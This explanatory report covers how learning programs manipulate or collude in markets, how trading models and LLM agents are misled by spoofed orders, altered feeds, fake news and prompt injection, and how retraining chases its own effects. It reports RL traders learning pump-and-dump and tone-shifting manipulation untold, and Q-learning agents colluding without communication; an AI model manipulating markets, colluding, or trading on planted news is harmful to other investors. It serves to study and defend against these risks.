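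In another version, the feedback traders respond equally to every past rise. Without speculators, the price then climbs to 10, 15, 17.5 and so on towards 20, and speculators only make it reach 20 at once. Overreaction depends on whether the followers are still buying at the last chance to trade before the asset's value becomes known. The model therefore suggests little overreaction from programs that look back a few seconds at a share whose value won't become clear for months, so the 1990 result may not apply directly to high-frequency trading.

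### Round trips that need no followers

In the first example, the trader broke even without followers because each unit moved the price by the same amount. If price impact isn't proportional to the size of the order, a trader may be able to profit without followers.

Suppose that an order moves the price, in cents, by the square root of the number of shares. A trader buys 100 shares one at a time, and each purchase adds a cent, so the price rises by 100 cents and the trader pays an average of about 50 cents above the starting price. The trader then sells all 100 shares in a single order, which lowers the price by only 10 cents. The average sale price is about 95 cents above the starting price, for a profit of about 45 cents a share. If large orders instead moved the price more than proportionally to their size, the trader could profit by buying in one order and selling in small ones.

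Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, studied when a trader can expect to profit from a series of purchases and sales that leaves their holdings unchanged. They showed that if the lasting part of price impact follows the same rule at all times, it must be proportional to trade size to exclude such profits. Gatheral (2010), in *No-Dynamic-Arbitrage and Market Impact*, extended the analysis to impact that fades, and found that excluding these profits limits which shapes of impact can go with which speeds of fading. For example, impact that fades exponentially must also be proportional to trade size.

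Changes in liquidity can have the same effect. Suppose a trader buys 100 units when each purchase raises the price by 0.01, then sells them when each sale lowers it by 0.005. The trader pays an average of 0.5 per unit above the starting price and sells at an average of 0.75 above it.

Economists generally use these results to reject models. If a formula for price impact implies free money, it is probably wrong, because someone would already have taken the money. But a trading firm may well train a program in a simulator that uses such a formula, and the program will learn to trade as if the formula were correct.

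Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether a program would learn to profit by manipulating the price. In their simulated market, an order ten times as large moves the price only about 26% further. The program had 21 steps in which to trade and had to end with no holdings. Its only inputs were the time, its holdings and the price. After 500 practice rounds, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one, a pattern known as pump-and-dump. If price impact were proportional to order size, every round trip would lose money at the paper's trading costs, so the profit comes from impact growing less than proportionally.

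The program was compared with a conventional method that was given the form of the market's equations and only had to estimate the numbers in them. The results depended on volatility, the size of the random price movements. With volatility set from Microsoft's share price in April 2018, no method made a statistically significant profit. At less than a fifth of that volatility, the program made a significant profit, while the conventional method lost money when given the same amount of data. In a still calmer market, the conventional method earned more than the program when given ten times as much data.

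In the realistic case, which deserves the most weight, even the best strategy with one buying speed and one selling speed, calculated with full knowledge of the equations, earned an average of 0.0032 per round trip, with a standard deviation of 0.1442. With results that variable, a trader would need about 7,800 round trips to tell the profit from luck. That would take about twelve years, since each round trip is meant to last 0.39 of a trading day.

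Another problem is that the program may have found a profitable strategy without learning much about how its own orders move the price. At each step, the published reward formula adds the value of whatever the program buys, where one would expect it to subtract that value. Tsaknaki and colleagues trace the program's preference for buying to this formula, and when they reverse the sign, the program sells for 20 steps instead. Because the rules force it to close its position at the end, both versions make a run of small trades in one direction and then one big trade back, which happens to be the profitable pattern in this market.

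None of these profits involves followers. Mizuta (2020), as described by Tsaknaki and colleagues, came closer to the provocation trade by using an artificial market that contained trend-followers. A genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by random variation and selection, also arrived at a pump-and-dump there, and its profit came from the trend-followers' reactions.

### Programs that build a bubble together

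The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji ran the most ambitious experiments on learning programs and price-followers. They used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every action in every situation, and updates the matching estimate each time it tries an action. It experiments a lot at first and later mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

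Dou, Goldstein and Ji's first paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), is about collusion, not bubbles. In it, Q-learning programs act as speculators with private information about an asset's value. The market also includes a market maker, noise traders whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value, and long-term investors who ignore new information. A speculator who trades aggressively on good information moves the price and leaves less profit for the others, so members of a cartel would trade less aggressively. The programs learned to do this without communicating, and earned more than they would have under competition.

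Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that the programs came to collude in different ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they learned that an aggressive trade pushes the price past a threshold, after which the others trade aggressively too and everybody earns less. When there was a lot, they stopped using aggressive strategies after some bad luck and never tried them again, which he calls "artificial stupidity". When there was a moderate amount, they stopped colluding.

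Collusion of this kind makes prices respond too little to information. It also reduces liquidity, which could leave the market more exposed to other shocks, but the collusion does not itself amplify them. Dou and colleagues were revising this paper for the *American Economic Review* by July 2025.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes how a few large informed speculators can profit by provoking positive-feedback investors in a market where arbitrageurs would like to correct the price but have limited means. The speculators can buy heavily together until the price is far above the asset's value, then sell together while the feedback investors are still holding. They can also create a negative bubble by selling first.

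An ordinary Q-learning program is reactive: it only responds to what has already happened. In the second paper, the economists used planning, or "coupled", Q-learning, which gives a program some structure for anticipating how events will develop. This probably matters because buying at an inflated price is a bad trade on its own and pays off only through a sale some steps later. In the example Goldstein presents, the planning programs respond to a real rise in the asset's value by buying until the price overshoots, then wind down until it is back at the true value. Reactive programs don't produce this path.

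Coordination is harder here than in an ordinary cartel. If two traders each buy 100 units in the worked trade, they take the price to 2, at an average cost of 1, and the followers, who still add half of any rise, take it to 3. If the two then sell side by side, the price falls to 1 and each makes 1 a unit, twice what either would have made alone. But a trader who sells first sells at prices between 3 and 2 and makes 1.5 a unit, which leaves 0.5 for the other. Each is therefore tempted to break the plan once the price peaks, even though it suited both at the start, a problem Dou calls time inconsistency.

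A cartel usually punishes cheats, for example with a price war. According to Dou, punishment is weak in this market because a deviation is difficult to penalise when no large bubble has formed. Presumably a speculator who quietly holds back early leaves no inflated price for the others to bring down.

The trained programs got past both obstacles without communicating, using what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. These seem to be a more elaborate form of the thresholds in the first paper. When feedback trading was strong, the programs settled on creating and exploiting bubbles. Dou's summary doesn't give figures for how strong feedback trading had to be or how large the bubbles were. In the much simpler model of De Long and colleagues, a feedback slope of half the passive slope doubles the response to news. That number can't be applied to the second paper's model, because its arbitrageurs,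 and its speculators who know that they move the price, would change it.

These results show that learning programs can find the strategy in a market where it works. The economists built such a market by including investors who keep following the price, arbitrageurs too weak to stop the bubble, and speculators with enough weight to affect the outcome. The simulation can't show whether any real market has that combination.

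### Do such experiments carry over to real markets?

Goldstein is more confident than this. When economists experiment on people, they worry about external validity, or whether people would behave the same way outside the laboratory. He writes that such concerns are "unlikely to arise" with AI agents, because the programs don't distinguish an experiment from a real market, and that the results are therefore quite credible for real markets. In his slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) more mildly called such experiments "less subject to external validity concerns".

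He has a point about one worry, since a Q-learning table doesn't behave better when an economist is watching. (A language model might, because it can sometimes tell from the text it reads that it is being tested.) But external validity also depends on whether the simulated market resembles a real one and whether anyone trades with the program the researchers tested. Their own results depend heavily on both the market and the program. Collusion in the first paper depends on the amount of noise, and manipulation in the second requires planning and strong feedback trading. To predict what would happen in a particular market, one would need to know how noisy it is, who follows prices there and which programs they use. Goldstein himself says that data on who relies on which algorithm aren't available.

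Research on programs that set shop prices has had a similar problem. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) reviews the dispute. Earlier researchers concluded that Q-learning programs kept prices high by learning to reward and punish one another, but later researchers traced the high prices to the learning process itself. Programs that used deep neural networks settled closer to the competitive price.

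*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that a more modern algorithm can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, but the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period deviation unprofitable in only 36% of the simulations. At one decision per trading day, 50,000 periods is about 200 years; at one per second, it is about 14 hours. A slow program would need the market and its rivals to stay the same for an unrealistically long time. A fast one might not, but it would have to find the pattern in much noisier data.

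Whether sellers settle at a high price also depends on the mix of participants. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a seller run by a language model held its price at 1.59 to encourage cooperation. Its rival, a Q-learning program, kept changing its price, and the language model eventually cut its own to 1.51. The pair never settled at a high price. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) shows mathematically that a single human who doesn't collude can make the market price low, though not necessarily as low as under full competition.

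These pricing studies involve sellers in a shop-like market, so they are only indirect evidence about bubbles. Still, they make it hard to dismiss concerns about the bubble experiments' external validity, which are probably the main reason to be cautious about those experiments.

### Mango Markets: borrowing against an inflated price

A trader can also exploit a system that doesn't trade but uses market prices to decide how much customers can borrow. Mango Markets was a crypto platform where customers could borrow against the current market value of their positions. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg built up a large position in futures on MNGO, the platform's own thinly traded token, and then bought the token itself on exchanges that Mango took its prices from. The price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango's software valued his position at the new price, and he borrowed and withdrew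 about $110 million worth of crypto that other customers had deposited. When MNGO fell again, the remaining collateral was worth far less than the loans. He later returned about $67 million.

Eisenberg avoided the sale, which is the difficult part of the worked trade. If a trader has paid an average of 0.5 for units now priced at 1 and can borrow 0.8 against each, they gain 0.3 a unit by never repaying. No follower has bought anything, and *k* is zero. The futures made the scheme more powerful because a fairly small purchase of tokens raised the value of a much larger position. Binance's rule of valuing USDe at the price on its own market had a similar weakness, although the forced selling of October 2025 can be explained without manipulation.

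Eisenberg maintained that he had only used the platform as designed. A jury in New York convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that he had made a false representation to Mango. The decision didn't establish that the trade was lawful or settle the civil suits that the CFTC and the SEC had filed in 2023.

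Mango's lending rule involved no learning, and a person designed the attack. It is still the clearest real example of someone provoking an automatic reaction to a price and profiting from it. Spoofers and people who write false headlines target a program's other inputs, and they may not have to buy anything to move the signal.

### What limits the profit?

Provoking followers is presumably hard, or many more traders would do it. Competition is one obstacle. Speculators who expect the same wave of buying bid the price up in advance, as in the model of De Long and colleagues, and those who have already bought race to sell first. Traders who recognise an artificial rise can also sell into it, which reduces *k* for whoever started it.

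A provoker also needs capital. In the worked trade, buying 200 units instead of 100 doubles the profit per unit as well as the number of units, so the total profit rises from 50 to 200. Someone who buys only 10 units lifts the price by 0.1 and the followers add 0.05, so fees of 0.1 a unit turn the trade into a loss. A provoker therefore has to trade on a large scale relative to the market's liquidity, and risks a large loss if the followers don't respond or real news moves the price against the trade. This is easier in a thin market, such as the one for MNGO, than in one like the market for E-minis, where the sums needed on an ordinary day would be enormous.

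A firm whose program loses money every time somebody provokes it will eventually adjust the program or switch it off. But it may take a while to notice, since following prices is often profitable when the rises are real. If the program makes 0.2 per unit on a genuine rise and loses 1 on a provoked one, it breaks even with one provoked rise for every five genuine ones. If provoked rises are less frequent than that, the followers still profit and have little reason to stop. Losses from provoked rises are also hard to identify, because each episode looks somewhat different and a provoked rise that collapses resembles a genuine one that didn't last.

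An exchange can see which accounts bought before a rise and sold at the top. Large, repeated round trips in the same asset stand out, but a single one could be an honest change of mind. When several traders act together, investigators have traditionally looked for messages or other evidence of an agreement. Goldstein points out that there will be no such messages if programs learn to coordinate through the price alone, as they did in the simulations.

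## How easily can trading models be misled by false orders and false news?

A trading model is easier to reach with false information than a face-recognition system, which an attacker can fool only by getting an altered face in front of its camera. Markets publish most of the data the model uses and let almost anyone add to it. When a customer with a brokerage account places an order, the exchange shows it to every firm that subscribes to its data, but can't tell whether the customer wants the order to trade. People can also post claims about a company on social media, usually before anybody has checked them, and programs that collect posts pass these claims on to trading models.

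False orders are riskier for the sender than false posts. Another trader may accept the order, which leaves the spoofer holding shares, and the exchange knows which account it came from. A post costs almost nothing and can come from an anonymous or stolen account. Neither earns anything by itself, so the sender also needs a position that gains when the models react, as in the provocation trades of the previous section.

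False orders or false news can move prices by misleading trading models only if they change the models' forecasts, the new forecasts change trades, and enough trades change to move the price. Researchers have often tested the first two steps but hardly ever the third.

### False orders

The best-known experiment on false orders dates from 2020 and used small models. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the models on Nasdaq order books from September and October 2019 (*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, 2021). Each model read one minute of data and predicted whether the price ten seconds later would be higher, lower or about the same. The models were right 34–37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. That advantage is small, but the researchers note that even profitable forecasting models usually beat a simple baseline by only a few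 percentage points.

For each hundredth of a second, the models received only one number from the order book, the average of the ten best buying prices and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares at $9.00 and sellers offer 1,000 at $9.01, so the average is $9.005. If someone adds an order to buy 1,000 shares at $8.91, the average drops to about $8.973, although nobody has traded. The same order at $9.00 would have lowered it by less than a fifth of a cent. Orders furthest from the market price therefore affect the average most, even though they are the least likely to trade.

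In the experiment, the attacker could add orders at those twenty prices, worth at most $100,000 in total, but could not change anyone else's. A search program worked out which orders would push the forecast away from the right answer. For comparison, the researchers also added random orders worth more than $2 million. These are the results for the plainest type of neural network they tested:

| Share | Normal accuracy | With random orders | With chosen orders | Average value of chosen orders |
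|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| General Electric | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

For Ford, the attacker's chosen orders made up only 0.4% of the shares in the order book. Small random disturbances had little effect on the models, which were trained on noisy market data. Nvidia was harder to attack because a share cost about $180, against $9 for Ford, and fewer shares traded. The attacker can add only whole shares, so the orders for Nvidia could be adjusted less finely.

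These numbers overstate what a real attacker could do, because the simulated attacker knew the model, the correct answer and the whole minute of data, including the part that hadn't happened yet when the early orders went in. Goldblum and colleagues call this unrealistic and used it only to probe the models. They then prepared fixed patterns of orders from past data and tried them on new minutes and on types of model they weren't designed for. On Ford data, these patterns turned 12–40% of the correct forecasts they targeted into the forecast the attacker wanted, while adding about 1% to the shares in the order book. Some of the patterns resembled human spoofing, though the search had been given no information about it.

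All of these results came from recorded data, where no other trader could respond to the false orders. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman simulated a market in which traders do respond. Some traders ignored the order book, and others learned from it which prices were likely to be accepted. Learning from the order book generally helped traders when there was no spoofer, but a spoofer could use fake orders to mislead the learners and push the price in the direction it wanted.

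When the simulated traders could change strategy in response to spoofing, fewer of them learned from the order book and the total gains from trading generally fell, so the harm went beyond the trades in which somebody was fooled. But in most versions of the market some traders kept learning from the book, and the spoofer could keep misleading them. Learning from the book is reasonable if most orders are genuine, just as following prices can remain profitable when manipulators provoke only a few of the rises.

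### Altered price data

An attacker who controls the data feed doesn't need to place orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021), which reports another experiment from 2020, considers a dishonest broker, a hacked broker, and an intruder on the connection between a broker and one trading program. In each case the program receives slightly false prices, while the real prices on the exchange are unaffected.

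The three neural networks read 25 minutes of prices and predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the next five. On unaltered data they were right about two times in three, which would be a remarkably good record for a five-minute forecast if it held up in live trading. The attacker computed one small pattern of price changes from three days of data in January 2018 and added it to data from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the price, or under four cents on shares that averaged $141.

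With the pattern added, the models predicted a rise for more than 92% of inputs on average. Half of the test inputs came before a rise, so a model that always predicts one is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Random changes of the same size moved the share of predicted rises by no more than about two percentage points. The attack was least effective in the week of 2–8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply.

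A pattern made for one of the three networks also worked on the other two, which predicted a rise for 93–95% of inputs in tests on IBM and Apple. Nehemya and colleagues point out that the networks shared the same data-preparation code, which probably explains much of the pattern's success on the other two. Firms that prepare their data differently may be less exposed to the same pattern.

An attacker who can rewrite a feed has much more power than one who can only place orders. Nehemya and colleagues justify assuming this power by arguing that false orders may have little effect, since the order book can change completely before they arrive, which is a fair objection to Goldblum's experiment. But someone who has already broken into a broker's systems could do many other kinds of damage, and comparing prices from two brokers would expose the rewritten feed.

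### False news

LLM trading agents read ordinary prose, so an attacker no longer needs mathematics to construct a misleading input. Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this in *Fake News, Real Crashes* with about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. It received prices, common technical indicators, its current holdings and some news, then chose to buy, sell or hold. The researchers recorded its normal decision for each stock, added one invented news item, and counted the attack as a success if the action or the number of shares changed.

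In the main test, invented information changed 62% of decisions, while text that tried to give the agent new instructions (prompt injection) changed only 14%. This makes sense because an agent has to abandon its task to follow injected instructions, but trading on news is part of its task, and a false report looks like any other. To check for chance variation, the researchers also reran the agent 150 times with nothing added, and its decision never changed.

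Two short reports of invented wrongdoing by executives changed the decision for all 15 stocks every time, while vague text about a shift in mood did so about half the time. In a separate set of invented events, 87% of the changed decisions went the way the false report was meant to push them. This figure would matter more than the 62% to anyone hoping to profit, because they need to know which way the agent will trade.

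The effective sample is smaller than 10,000 decisions. The 62% comes from 25 invented items, each tried ten times on each of 15 stocks, with a setting that made the agent's answers vary very little. All the stocks were tested on the same trading day, so there were only 15 normal decisions to change, ten to hold and five to buy. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of the hold decisions but only 12% of the buy decisions. On a day when the agent would normally buy more of the 15 stocks, the average could have been quite different. Wang and Saxena also concede that their check doesn't show what adding a harmless block of text would have done.

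When the researchers removed the signs of authority or urgency from one invented report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. They conclude that the agent responds to how credible a report looks rather than to whether anyone can verify it. That may well be right, but they tested each report on only one stock, with five repeats per wording.

#### Larger models and unmarked news

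In the main test, the invented item carried a label marking it as adversarial, which should have made the attack harder. The researchers also ran a smaller test with ordinary, unlabelled headlines, using the 12 invented events that had worked best on the main agent. Four models from three companies changed 46–72% of their decisions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ignored every labelled item but changed 46% of its decisions without the label. A safety test that labels its attacks can therefore make a model look much more resistant than it is.

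Larger models did somewhat better. On five of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o-mini changed 65% of its decisions, GPT-4o 44%, and GPT-5, a model that reasons at length before answering, 45%. Wang and Saxena take this to mean that reasoning is no defence. But GPT-4o changed 93% of its decisions after reading invented hard facts and none after the fake indicators, while GPT-5 changed 43% after the invented facts and 60% after the indicators. GPT-5 was therefore much harder to fool with invented facts, at least in this test of five stocks with three repeats each. None of these models was at the frontier by October 2026, though Wang and Saxena argue that people who trade on fast-moving news will choose cheap, quick models anyway.

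### One false report or many

A single false report, if sufficiently concrete, changed the trading decision every time in Wang and Saxena's tests on three stocks, even when they surrounded it with up to 240 other headlines. But those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the claim. In a real market, a company or news agency might deny a serious false report within minutes, as happened in 2013 with the false report of explosions at the White House.

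Subtler falsehoods seem to work only in large numbers. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a team of GPT-4o-mini agents to trade Apple shares. One analyst read social media, another read company accounts and a third read news, and a coordinator combined their views. The researchers replayed November 2021 and replaced between 15% and 75% of the posts the social media analyst read with invented ones. They assumed that these posts got past any filter.

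When the invented posts were positive or negative at random, the team's return rose slightly. When they were all negative, the social media analyst became much more pessimistic, but the coordinator's outlook shifted only about half as much because the other two analysts countered the pessimism. The return over the month fell by 0.6 percentage points with 15% hostile posts and by 4.4 points with 75%. A single agent that read everything itself lost 5–6 points. Sua and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

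Using several agents doesn't alone protect against being misled. In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, three analysts that debated the news before a trader acted were misled almost as often as a single agent, 74% of the time against 75%. Other arrangements did much better, and a later section considers them as defences.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took a slower approach, making small edits to genuine news about Bitcoin. Its program tracked which kinds of edit had changed the trading agent's earlier decisions and used those more often. Over 60 days in March and April 2023, 69% of the news that the agent retrieved was false. On 16 of those days (27%), the agent made a different decision than it had with the unedited news. The best rival method changed the decision on 13 days, and a difference of three days is too small to say much about which method is better.

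Besides using false news, the attack program altered the agent's standing instructions to encourage errors such as overconfidence, which no outsider could do just by publishing text. Without the altered instructions, it changed 14 decisions instead of 16, so most of the effect seems to have come from the news.

### Does a misled agent lose money?

Attacks that change a trading agent's decisions don't always make them worse. In the Bitcoin experiment, the agent earned 23.5% with clean news and 22.3% under Liu and colleagues' attack, but between 40% and 53% under the three rival attacks, presumably by luck. Because the test covered only one asset over 60 days, the agent's return is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

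The Apple result has a similar weakness. Apple's share price rose by about a tenth that month, so an agent that sold in response to hostile posts missed the rise. In a falling month, the same posts might have saved it money. Sua and colleagues also report that the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its variability, rose when 15% of the posts were hostile but fell by about 5.5 to 6 when at least 30% were. The ratio is normally given as an annual figure, which here means multiplying a daily one by about 16, so a few bad days in a single month can produce a large fall.

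Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading on six stocks, giving each agent $10,000 and letting it borrow another $10,000. False good news every day left the agents $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock did very well. False bad news cost them $309. A single false item hardly changed the result. The attacker controlled the direction of the trades, but whether they made money depended on how prices moved.

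The largest loss comes from *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026) by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov. According to Wang and Saxena's account, Rizvani and colleagues changed one day's headlines in ways that a program would read but a person wouldn't see. Their trading system combined a neural network's price forecast with a language model's judgement of the news, and they tried nine language models. In the worst case, the annual return fell by 17.7 percentage points. One day of altered headlines can have this much effect if it makes the system miss a large gain or buy before a large fall. This was the worst result from many combinations, so a typical victim should expect a smaller loss.

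In all these experiments, prices follow their recorded path whatever the agent does. David Byrd's *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) removes this limitation by simulating a market. In the simulation, a reinforcement-learning trader could use a language model to post on a social media feed that other traders followed. It learned to adjust the tone of its posts to increase its profit, although nobody had told it to manipulate anyone. As with the bubble experiments in the previous section, the result depends on the researcher's choice to include traders who react to the signal.

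### Could small price changes crash a whole market?

Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Black Tuesday Attack* that an attacker could trade a few stocks to shift their prices slightly, in a pattern that makes many firms' models forecast a crash. The firms would then sell, causing the crash. The attack would be hard to detect because the forecasts would turn out to be correct. The paper outlines the attack without providing a detailed implementation, so its conclusion depends on every step of the argument being correct.

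Goldblum's and Nehemya's experiments on market data give good support to the claim that small changes can reverse a forecast. There is also some evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's model. Hofweber and colleagues rely on research on image recognition, where a picture altered to fool one model often fools others trained on similar data. They assume the same holds between trading firms because most of the data is public. But the trading models in the experiments shared their training data and, in Nehemya's case, their code. A firm that adds private data or prepares public data in its own way would be harder to attack, and nobody outside the firm could check in advance whether the attack would work.

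It is much less certain that an attacker could produce the necessary prices. Nehemya's attacker inserted false prices into a data feed, and Goldblum's added orders without changing the prices in the order book. An attacker in the real market would have to keep the prices of several stocks on a precise path, minute by minute, while everyone else's trades pushed them off it. Hofweber and colleagues note that image models can be fooled by changes to a few pixels, so manipulating a few stocks might be enough, but the attacker would still have to contend with other people's trades, which isn't a problem when altering an image.

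In the final step, the sales must trigger more sales, and the loop gain from the first section helps show how strong that feedback would need to be. If the market only amplified the attacker's own push, turning a 0.02% change into a 10% crash would take a multiplier of 500, or a loop gain of 0.998. A reversed forecast could require less amplification, because a small change in the input might set off large sales. If the first wave of those sales lowered prices by 2%, a multiplier of 5, or a loop gain of 0.8, would be enough for a 10% fall. Whether a crash followed would then depend largely on how much money would follow the misled forecasts at once, which the paper doesn't establish.

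The economic damage that Hofweber and colleagues fear would also require share prices to stay down much longer than they did in May 2010, when US prices recovered within minutes once buyers returned. They acknowledge that an attempt might fail and that its chance of success is hard to estimate. Their argument is a good reason to test forecasting models against manipulated prices, but it isn't good evidence that anyone could crash a national stock market this way.

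### How far do the results carry over to real trading?

Most of these experiments are open-loop tests on past prices, which can't respond to the attack or to the trades it causes. The attacks could therefore look either stronger or weaker than they would be in a real market. Real traders might recognise a false report and trade against it, or accept a spoofer's orders before the spoofer could cancel them. But if many agents bought on the same false report, the price would rise, and other programs might treat the rise as confirmation.

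The agents are also simpler than a careful firm's system would be. Many firms discard implausible data before it reaches a model, limit how much a program can buy, and require a person to approve unusual trades. Wang and Saxena's agent put about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power into the trades prompted by false good news. Limiting each trade to 5% of buying power would have capped it at $1,000, though the agent would have been just as easy to mislead. Academic designs also tend to lack basic checks on news. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviewed 15 of them and found none that both verified where a report came from and compared it with other outlets.

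Trading firms mostly keep their models secret. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, studied firms in the Netherlands that trade with their own money and estimated in 2023 that 80–100% of their trading algorithms used machine learning. But machine learning can mean anything from a simple regression to a large neural network, and the study predates today's LLM agents.

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting ordinary investors connect outside AI agents that trade for them, and Wang and Saxena report that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have introduced agent features too. These accounts resemble the experimental agents more closely than a trading firm's systems do, because a customer can connect a general-purpose language model and may not add any checks. The brokers don't disclose in their announcements how many customers do this, how much money the agents control, or what news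 they read. Wang and Saxena write of "thousands of agents" that read the same feeds, but they leave the number of agents open and know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were behind the 2013 crash.

At $16,000 an agent, it would take about 256,000 misled agents to match the $4.1 billion that Waddell & Reed set out to sell in May 2010. In a small company whose shares trade $1 million a day, about 60 agents would match the whole day's trading. If false news aimed at LLM agents starts to move prices, it will probably do so first in small stocks and minor crypto tokens, where a few dozen similar accounts are enough.

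## What goes wrong when a model learns from data it has influenced?

Firms regularly retrain their models because old data become outdated as markets change. If a model's decisions helped produce the new data, the model may keep adjusting to changes it caused, or settle on an answer that looks more accurate than it is. An opponent who knows how the model learns can also choose the data it learns from.

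### Retraining that chases its own effects

A bank that predicts a high risk of default will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce its subject, prediction that changes the data it is later tested or trained on. People usually respond to changing data by retraining the model, and the paper works out when that succeeds.

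The simplest case is a model that estimates an average. Suppose the average would be 10 if the published estimate were zero, and each unit of the estimate shifts the real average by *s*. Each round of retraining sets the new estimate to the average that the old one produced:

*θ*(*t*+1) = 10 + *s* *θ*(*t*).

A positive *s* means that the estimate partly fulfils itself, as when sellers ask for whatever a price estimate suggests. A negative *s* means that it partly defeats itself, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers away. Starting from an estimate of 0 (and rounding):

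| Round | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = −0.8 | *s* = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 3.3 | −4.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 15.9 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 4.1 | −9.0 |

With *s* = 0.5, the estimate approaches 20, where it equals the average it produces. With *s* = −0.8, it swings back and forth but settles at about 5.6. With *s* = −1.2, an estimate of about 4.5 would equal the average it produces, but each retraining moves the estimate further from that value. Every estimate in the last column fits its training data perfectly, so checking the model against those data wouldn't reveal the problem.

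Perdomo and colleagues extend this to models with many adjustable numbers, using three quantities. Sensitivity, *ε*, is the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The other two describe the loss, the error score that training is meant to minimize. Smoothness, *β*, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change slightly. Strong convexity, *γ*, is the least curvature of the loss around its lowest point. The less curved the loss is, the further a small change in slope can move that point.

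Together they limit the effect of one round of retraining. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most *ε*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most *εβ*, which moves the best model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. So if *ε* is smaller than *γ*/*β*, each round changes the model less than the one before, and retraining settles on a single answer. The ratio *εβ*/*γ* is an upper limit on the loop gain of retraining. For squared errors, *β* equals *γ*, so the condition is *ε* < 1, which matches the table.

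Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail when the condition doesn't hold, but doesn't always. They simulated a lender using 18,357 real borrowers' records, in which applicants could alter three of ten details, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. With full retraining, the model settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and never settled when they reacted strongly. The model also settled under weak reactions when the lender adjusted it in small steps, even though every strength of reaction they tried was above the limit they could prove safe for that method.

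Retraining does worse when the outcome reacts suddenly to the forecast. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Repeated retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and it is wrong by 1 every time. A constant forecast of one half would be wrong by only one half, but retraining never reaches it.

### A stable model isn't always the most accurate one

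A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. It is optimal if no other model has a lower average error when each is tested on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each ten percentage points added to the forecast raise the chance of heads by one point. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, because the coin lands heads about 72.2% of the time after that forecast.

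The optimal forecast is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.2000, against 0.2006 for the stable forecast, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. The gain is tiny here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model are close together when the data respond weakly to the model. But it shows that a model's error can fall either because the model has improved or because it has made the world more predictable.

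### Bond dealers and their own quotes

Corporate bonds trade mostly through dealers. A dealer buys at one price and sells at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. A narrow spread attracts more customers, but some of the extra ones are better informed and trade just before the price moves against the dealer. *REFLEX* (Nagarajan and Ashok, 2026) points out that a dealer who uses machine learning to set quotes retrains its model on the trades that its own quotes attract.

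In their model, this produces the back-and-forth pattern of a negative *s*. After a period of narrow spreads, the data contain a lot of informed trading. The retrained program assumes that this volume doesn't depend on the spread, so it calculates that a wider spread would earn more on each of those trades. The wider spread drives informed customers away, so the next data contain few of them and the program narrows the spread again. Nagarajan and Ashok call the size of this reaction the retraining modulus. The swings die out if it is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

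The modulus is *εβ*/*γ* again, but calculated from things a dealer can estimate from its own records before it starts retraining. These are how strongly trading volume responds to the spread, how sharply the dealer's profit falls on either side of its best quote, and how quickly informed trading increases as the spread narrows. The ratio *γ*/*β* is then the stability headroom, the steepest response from informed customers that retraining can tolerate. Nagarajan and Ashok estimated both for 1990 to 2026:

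| | Calm markets | Crises |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom, investment-grade bonds | 1,207.7 | 275.9 |
| Headroom, high-yield bonds | 93.5 | 21.8 |
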